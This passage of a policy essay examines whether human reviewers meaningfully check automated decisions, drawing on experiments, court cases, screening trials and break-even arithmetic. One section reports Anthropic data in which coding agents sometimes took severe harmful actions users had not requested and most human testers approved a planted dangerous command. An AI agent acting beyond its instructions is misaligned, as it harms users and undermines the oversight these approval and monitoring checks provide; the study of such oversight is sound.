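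The researchers used the results to train two kinds of software to predict how well an applicant would do. Both used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind left both characteristics out.

The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources (HR) and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals had no AI advice, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. The advice gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic that the software used. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair one would not. They also paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen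 applicants had performed, which gave them some reason to take care.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, and followed neither closely. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. But the AI's grades did have some influence, even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics.

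Without AI, the professionals as a group favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. The generic AI pushed choices towards men and against Italians. Human review did not remove the software's bias, although the two publications on the experiment describe the gender result differently. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the JRC report describes less discrimination against men overall, with a reversal among male professionals.

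The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Before the task, the researchers asked them which kinds of applicant they favoured. Those who said they preferred Italians, for instance, chose more Italians, and this preference had about as much influence with advice from either AI as without any. So a professional who received fair advice could still reject it and choose the kind of applicant she already preferred.

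The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports this, but the conclusion seems a little too simple, because the professionals resisted good advice while the generic AI still moved their choices in a discriminatory direction. For premise 3, the most important result is that whether the advice was discriminatory made no difference to how often they followed it, though it should have.

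The professionals also lost money by not following the AI. The table compares the average result from the applicants they chose with the average from those the AI recommended.

| | Loan: units repaid | Job: correct sums |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Chosen with fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
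| Recommended by fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals who worked without AI did no better than chance. This makes their resistance look unwise, although the gap between them and the software is probably exaggerated. The researchers developed the software on the same applicants the professionals had to choose between, without keeping a separate group for a final test, so it might have done worse with new applicants.

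A manager would have learned very little by asking these professionals whether they trusted the software too much. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Those using the discriminatory AI rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which they were using.

Thirteen participants later gave interviews. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines for their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. Without that feedback, it would be hard to learn when to trust a tool. The interviews also suggest that frequent overrides may be poor evidence of good oversight, because these professionals went against strong recommendations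 nearly half the time, partly to favour the kind of applicants they preferred.

### What helps and what backfires

According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. This makes sense if anchoring is part of the problem, because a reviewer who has not seen the score cannot start from it. An office could also record the officer's decisions before and after she sees the score, to learn how often she changes her mind and in which direction. But she would have to do all the work she did before the office bought the software, so managers who wanted to save time might require this only for a sample of cases.

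Explanations, which are meant to help reviewers notice when advice rests on bad reasons, are a less reliable remedy. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, cite two experiments. In one, by Bansal and others, explanations made people more willing to accept advice but no more accurate. In the other, some explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate. The JRC's software explained its advice by grading each characteristic, and the professionals followed the discriminatory version just as often.

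*Trusting the Tool* adds the qualification that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. Suppose the software tells an officer that an applicant earned €2,400 in March, and links to the payslip. The officer can open it and see whether the figure is right. If the software instead shows a chart in which "income" contributed 0.3 to the score, she has nothing to check, though she may feel better informed. Similarly, a language model's citations help if the reviewer can quickly find the cited passage and see whether it supports the answer.

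Reviewers can still go wrong when they actually check an answer. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to check them. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, may explain this. Someone who expects an answer to be right can easily find a web page that seems to support it.

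Recchia and colleagues had tried to counter this bias in their first study by showing half the participants the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. That can happen when the model is usually right. If it is right on 75 per cent of questions, for example, a gain of ten percentage points on the rest adds only 2.5 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of just over three points on the questions it got right would cancel that gain. An employer interested only in average accuracy might therefore see no benefit in the method, but an applicant whom the software had wrongly rejected might still prefer a reviewer who used it.

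Training helps with some errors. In another flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training on automation bias and the errors it causes made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems that the computer failed to report. This difference is plausible, since a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question. Training officers on known errors might therefore help them with the applications that software flags, but do little for those it wrongly fails to flag.

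In the same experiment, crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This is a reason for concern about the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match, though the Act says they must do so separately. Two officers who looked at the same score and then discussed it would be more like the crews.

Warnings about bias have had some success. Daish and colleagues asked 48 people without relevant expertise to make simulated parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the charts, people's decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone, and were slightly fairer than with the recommendations only. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so the charts contained no real information about the advice.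 Any benefit probably came from reminding people to think about fairness. It is unclear whether a reminder would still work after an officer had seen it every day for a year.

### From the laboratory to the office

Many of these experiments used people who had no stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to do unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that suited their work, and studies with a similar design that did find bias found much weaker evidence of it. The numbers are small, and the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, but the results suggest that the bias found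 in laboratories partly reflects how little participants care about the task.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found less bias among people with relevant training. It compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public who received the same kind of AI advice. The researchers classed 9.0 per cent of the public's responses as automation bias, compared with 3.9 per cent of the cadets'. Whatever made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice does not seem to have made them similarly more likely to accept correct advice. The study covered cases where people followed wrong advice, but not cases where the AI failed to mention a problem.

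Expertise does not make people immune, however. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which professional pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could show whether there was a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not justify doing so. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 study by Wang and others in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help.

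The figure for the clinicians is a share of their errors, not of all the scans they read, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If they had misread ten scans out of 100, automation bias would have explained four or five of those errors. The 7 per cent in the pathology study and the 65 per cent among Skitka's students measure different things, so averaging these figures would not predict how often a benefits officer will approve a wrong refusal.

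Real responsibility could make a reviewer more careful than a student in a simulator. She has training, she may have to defend her decision, and she knows that a family may depend on the money. But she also has a backlog, a manager and perhaps years of experience in which the software was nearly always right. An hour-long experiment cannot reproduce those years, and they may not make her more likely to defer to the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, but later drifted back towards their old habits.

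## Rubber-stamping found by courts and investigators

Courts, journalists and auditors have examined several organisations whose staff worked with such software for months or years. Their evidence is less clear than that from a laboratory experiment, because nobody planted errors and counted how many the reviewers caught. Investigators had to infer whether staff exercised judgement from how long they spent on each case, how often they overrode the software, what they said about the work, and what happened on appeal.

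### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PXDX to check claims for tests and treatments that patients had already received. The software flagged a claim if the procedure was not on Cigna's list of accepted procedures for the diagnosis. Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds, so one of Cigna's medical directors had to sign each denial.

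In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records of these denials, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. To spend five minutes on each claim, Cigna would have needed nearly 80 doctors doing nothing else. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One described the job as "click and submit". Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases.

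A proper review of each claim would have cost more than the denial saved. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Officials expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that the company had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim.

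One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients take a denial to outside review, and Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal at all.

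Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment, that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody went without care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

A committee of the US Congress then asked Cigna for documents. ProPublica reports that the committee's chair pointed to Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where about 80 per cent of appeals against refused procedures succeeded. That figure does not indicate how many PXDX denials were wrong, because the Medicare Advantage refusals came before treatment and through a different process, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Two Cigna members also sued the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that Cigna had broken a state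 rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review.

According to the former employees, the doctors had nothing in front of them on which to base a medical judgement. Premise 3 would therefore be false even if most of the denials were correct under Cigna's policies.

### Uber's specialists in Kraków

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud by drivers. Uber said that members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the litigation by the law firm BDK Advokati, two of them had to decide under internal protocols whether to deactivate the driver's account. Deactivation was final, and the driver lost the income.

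The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that a court in Amsterdam accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side. The company could not show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then made its decision based on the conversation. Turner (2023), a barrister whose profile describes the case, stresses that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on humans in the loop.

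Uber lost because it had not convincingly documented the specialists' work, which no other party could have done. That seems fair, even though the specialists may have studied each driver's trips with care and the court did not find that the team had ignored the evidence. AMS, the Austrian employment service, did better because it could cite training, interviews and a power to correct the score.

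Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions to those made solely by machine. A driver could demand an explanation because the court had found the human review symbolic. In three linked cases against Uber and a rival company, Ola, the court required the companies to explain the factors and their general weight fully enough for a driver to understand the reasons, and did not let them withhold everything as trade secrets. Metikoš regrets the limit, because someone may need the same explanation when a person makes the final decision but software played a crucial part.

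Ola's software calculated a fraud probability score for its drivers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, this was one of the automated decisions the appeal court identified, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. The lower court had been narrower. It saw no proof that Ola's earning profiles, irregularity checks or trip assignments had a significant effect, but took a different view of automatic penalties and deductions for invalid rides, EU Law Analysis (2021) reports.

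Uber was slow to comply with the ruling on its drivers and incurred €584,000 in penalties in October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found no human had taken part, even to rubber-stamp the decisions, when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or removed them for low ratings.

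Uber says it will appeal. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If both decisions stand, having a reviewer whose work Uber cannot document will have left it in the same position under Article 22 as having no reviewer.

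### One override in a hundred

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people by their supposed potential for work. According to GISWatch, a report series on digital rights, the software scored each piece of information about a person from 0 to 8. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Some of the information came from an interview that sounded open, but the question about the main obstacle to finding work had only 22 permitted answers, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The software put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

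Clerks could accept or refuse the software's result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which they overrode it in just under one case in 100. It explains that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. These reasons suggest that the rate was not low simply because the software was nearly always right.

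The labour ministry introduced the profiles as advice, with staff making the final decision. It also wanted job centres to handle cases more uniformly. Clerks could hardly serve both aims, since every override made the results less uniform.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of support programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. This made the clerk's judgement matter more than usual, since a person with a bad profile had no formal way to get anyone else to correct it.

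Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which data the job centres could collect. That problem would have existed even if the clerks had examined every profile carefully, so the ruling is not a finding about their judgement.

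### Domestic violence scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police ask her a set of questions and enter the answers into a system called VioGén. The software rates the risk that he will attack her again, and the rating affects how much protection she gets. Officers can change the rating if they see reason to.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation, reports officials' estimate that Spanish police accept about 95 per cent of the risk scores from VioGén, an algorithm used in domestic violence cases. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk.

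The 55 deaths are a terrible record, but even an attentive officer might not have foreseen them. By the interior ministry's figures, about 8 per cent of women with a negligible score and 14 per cent of those with a low score reported further harm. An officer reviewing 100 negligible scores would have had to identify the eight or so women who would go on to report it. The officer might still raise many of the scores, since protecting someone unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than leaving someone to be killed, but the police would need enough staff to provide the extra protection.

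Better evidence about the officers comes from the Spanish organisation Eticas, which studied the system from outside. According to its own summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk score in 5 per cent of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. The danger to a woman does not fall when officers are overworked, so the drop in overrides suggests that they sometimes accept scores they would otherwise have questioned. Only 35 per cent of the women interviewed for Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* knew their score, and the rest could not easily have told an officer that it was too low.

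The ministry replied that the audit lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. Eticas says its sample is not representative, but the objection does not affect the 95 per cent figure, which officials also gave. The ministry also confirmed that it had refused Eticas's requests to audit the system from inside, according to the elDiario.es report copied in the AI Incident Database. This refusal weakens its complaint about the small sample.

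Professor López-Ossorio, who defended VioGén to ABC News, said that officers experienced with the tool tend to trust it, and that it significantly reduces bias in professionals' judgements. That could justify much of the officers' agreement with the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that some officers rely on the software blindly and few have training in gender-based violence, but that hardly anyone thinks women would be safer without it. Of the cases here, VioGén has the most serious consequences and perhaps the weakest evidence of rubber-stamping.

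### Approving an agent's commands

People who use software agents, which are programs that carry out work with several steps, such as writing code and running it, now face a similar task many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that in March 2026, the AI company's coding agent by default asked for approval before changing any file or running any command. The user had to decide whether each action was safe.

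Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so a careful user might also approve nearly all of them. However, users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for whole tasks. Users who reject a plan are at least reading it, though they may want something done differently and not have spotted any danger.

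Anthropic tested vigilance more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers rejected only six that the check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943.

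The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also designed the comparison and used it to support a change to its own product. It reports that, among sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But this second comparison was not randomised, and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

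Anthropic concluded that most users should stop approving each action. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default on several subscription plans. The user takes over again if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The high rejection rate for plans somewhat supports this division, since users seem to engage more with a few large questions than with hundreds of small ones.

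### Robodebt, where nobody checked

Australia's Robodebt scheme mostly had no human reviewer. From 2015 the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payslips, but under Robodebt recipients had to explain the discrepancies. If they did not, software typically spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

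Suppose a student had no work and received benefits for 13 fortnights, then found a job and earned A$13,000 over the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, treat A$6,500 as income she had concealed, and bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

In November 2019 the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt of this kind invalid in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student. The government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis, and later agreed to refund or cancel the debts. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

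A human check alone would not have prevented this. An officer who saw only the two income figures and the calculated debt would have found the arithmetic correct and signed. To stop the student's debt, the officer would have needed to know what the student had earned in each fortnight, and that the law based benefits on those amounts, not on an average. The officer would also have needed the power to obtain payslips, and permission to close the case without a debt if none arrived.

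Even then, the caseworker could have protected only the people whose files reached her. The error was in the method, so ending it required someone with the authority to suspend the whole scheme. The scheme had gone ahead even though government lawyers raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before it began, so a caseworker with a queue of files would not have had much chance of stopping it.

### What the reviewers lacked

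Volume is the most common problem. Cigna's doctors could not have read 300,000 files in the time they spent, Polish clerks lacked time to consider the profiles, and the testers in Anthropic's study became less vigilant as the requests accumulated. Only the Cigna records show that managers sent reviewers a measure of speed. But an office can create the same pressure without a formal target by giving staff more cases than they can examine.

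Reviewers at Cigna could not do the task because they lacked the information they needed, and at Uber nobody asked the drivers for their side. The Polish clerks had the formal authority to refuse a profile, but they expected their supervisors to hold it against them if they did. A regulator who read only the procedure would have missed this and concluded that the clerks were free to disagree.

The users of coding agents had fewer of these handicaps. They could see the command and reject it with one click, and no supervisor would punish them for it. Most of the testers still approved the dangerous command. Reviewers with full files and real authority may therefore still miss most errors if their organisation also asks them to approve hundreds of routine outputs.

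### The cases nobody investigates

These examples cannot show how common rubber-stamping is, because journalists look for scandals and people sue when something has gone wrong. If an officer notices that software has misread a payslip and pays the applicant, there is no appeal and no news story. Successful reviews come to light mostly by accident. The police reviewers who discarded most of the matches in the EU's passenger data appear in a court judgment only because a human rights group had challenged the system.

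Failures can also stay hidden. ProPublica needed internal records to learn how little time Cigna's doctors had spent reviewing claims, which patients could not tell from a signed denial letter. If Cigna's estimate of appeals was right, most patients paid or gave up. Measuring the true rate of rubber-stamping would require case records from a random sample of offices, including those that have drawn no complaints.

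## When a human and a machine decide better together

If the rules are partly meant to ensure accuracy, premise 4 depends on whether a careful reviewer removes more errors than she adds. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) points out that reviewers sometimes fail to correct wrong advice and sometimes "correct" advice that was right. Automation bias explains only the failures to correct, but the other mistake can do more damage, because good software is right far more often than it is wrong.

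### The break-even condition

Take decisions with only two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a claim. Let e be the share of cases in which the software is wrong. Let h be the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of its right outputs that she overrides. With two answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right decision, and overriding a right output always gives a wrong one. Out of all the cases, she therefore corrects a share of h × e and spoils a share of f × (1 − e). Her review improves accuracy only if

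h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer overrides 60 per cent of the 50 wrong outputs and only 5 per cent of the 950 right ones. On average, she corrects 30 errors but introduces 47.5 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 67.5.

There are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so to break even she would have to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. She is only 12 times as likely. To break even while still catching 60 per cent of the errors, she could override at most about 3.2 per cent of the right outputs.

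In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be right. In the example, only 30 out of 77.5 are right, or 39 per cent. An office could estimate this percentage by re-examining a sample of the overridden cases, provided it can find out the right answers.

The table shows what the same reviewer does to 1,000 cases when the software is better or worse.

| Software's errors | Corrected by reviewer | Created by reviewer | Errors after review |
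|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 |

The reviewer reduces the total number of errors if the software is wrong in more than about 7.7 per cent of cases, and increases it if the software is wrong less often. If an office replaced software that makes 50 errors with software that makes 10, the total after review would fall only from 67.5 to 53.5.

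In practice h and f would probably change too. The errors that remain in better software may be subtle, which would lower h. A reviewer who has learned to trust the software may override it less often, whether it is right or wrong, and if she never overrides it, she has no effect on accuracy. The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because an officer who rightly rejects the software's calculation of a benefit may replace it with another wrong amount.

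### When one kind of error matters more

So far a wrong refusal has counted the same as a wrong payment. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs are refusals, of which 30 are wrong, and 800 are payments, of which 20 are wrong. If the same reviewer checks everything, wrong payments fall from 20 to 16.5, but wrong refusals rise from 30 to 51, because most of the correct outputs are payments and each one she overrides becomes a wrong refusal. If wrong refusals are worse than wrong payments, her review has increased the more harmful type of error.

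If the office asked her to check only the refusals, she would correct 18 of the 30 wrong ones and mistakenly pay 8.5 people whom the software had rightly refused. The total would fall to 40.5. She is no more accurate than before, but 15 per cent of the refusals are wrong, which is well above her break-even point.

An office might also decide that a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong payment. It would then be worth having her check refusals if more than about 1.6 per cent of them were wrong. Such a weighting can justify review even when review lowers overall accuracy, but someone has to choose the weight and defend it.

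### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a person sued for a debt does not respond, a US court can grant the creditor a default judgment without a trial. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 per cent of defendants respond, so if the court's staff miss a flaw in the creditor's papers, probably nobody else will notice it. The staff handle up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The files in the study's sample averaged about 55 pages.

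The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. Four per cent had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt that was too old to sue over. In another 10 per cent, the amount was inconsistent and the court should have reduced it, and 32 per cent contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. The court had not rejected any of 92 randomly sampled requests on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had major defects.

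An assistant developed with the court is based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI language model. For each requirement, the software finds relevant pages, extracts quotations and confirms that they appear in the file. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passages so the user can check them.

To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. Their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, at about 94 per cent compared with about 88, so they made nearly 50 per cent fewer errors. Accuracy improved most clearly on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment.

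The assistant alone was right about 93 per cent of the time, averaged over the seven requirements. The students who used it did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes, but if they corrected about four of the seven errors in every 100 answers and still ended up with six errors, they must also have spoilt about three correct answers. These rough figures suggest that the students were only just above the break-even point.

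For the people being sued, the most important result is how often students stopped a judgment that should not have gone through. When the amount claimed was inflated, students without the assistant caught the problem in 11 of 18 reviews, and those with it in 17 of 18. When the court should have rejected the case outright, students without the assistant caught the problem in 8 of 11 reviews, and those with it in 9 of 11. These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small, and much of the overall gain came from students no longer rejecting valid claims.

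Some students also accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. This happened only a few times for each requirement, and the gains from following correct recommendations outweighed these errors. But the students used the assistant for one session, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to rely on it too much or too little over weeks or months. They are planning a year-long study at the court.

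### Screening for cancer and child neglect

Breast screening provides much larger numbers. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to this method or the usual one.

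Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of breast cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. They correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms. Radiologists using AI also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The final analysis mainly counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University presents this as 12 per cent fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment for cancers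 that would never have harmed them.

MASAI also had no group in which software read the mammograms alone, so it cannot show that the radiologists improved on the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, close enough to count as no worse. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many as two radiologists. The evidence that a radiologist with AI finds more cancers than two radiologists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the combination finds more than AI alone.

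The best field evidence of people catching a machine's errors comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the model, often zeros where there should have been a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with those they should have seen.

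Staff relied on more than the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Among the families they then visited, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Families who should have had the high-risk flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points.

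Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all families with a high-risk flag and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake, which is a modest difference. A database fault led staff to investigate some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues also could not calculate a proper h and f, because staff were supposed to consider more than the score, so leaving a correctly flagged family alone was not necessarily an error.

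### Why the average pair falls short

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, it measured differences in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. An employer interested only in performance would therefore, on average, have done better to use whichever was better alone.

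The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as an officer does when deciding whether to pay or refuse a claim. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people and machines together seemed to do slightly better than either alone, though this could have been chance.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

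| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made on the birds to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent. On the hotel reviews, where they did little better than chance, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review would become less useful in the long run, because people outperform AI at fewer and fewer tasks.

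Newer AI has not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did nearly all the finding and reading of papers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may contain errors. The second comparison also rests on fewer than a tenth of the results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone.

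In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors who could use GPT-4 did hardly any better on a test of diagnostic reasoning than doctors who couldn't, although GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent, doctors with access to it 76 per cent, and doctors without it 74 per cent. This was a single trial with written cases, so it doesn't show how doctors would do with real patients or with a newer model.

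### Judges who override risk scores

In many US courts, judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

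All the judges could consider facts that the algorithm ignored. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the better judges were less likely to release defendants who had aggravating circumstances or faced charges of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are a weak indicator of future behaviour. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful minority may be about six people. Basing a training programme on their habits would be unwise without more evidence.

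It is also hard to show that an override was a mistake. As with the borrowers a lender refuses, nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the random assignment of cases to judges. Judges may also have aims besides prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended. Whether those overrides were errors depends on how one weighs the two outcomes. But departures from the tool were also associated with longer sentences for black defendants, which is harder to defend.

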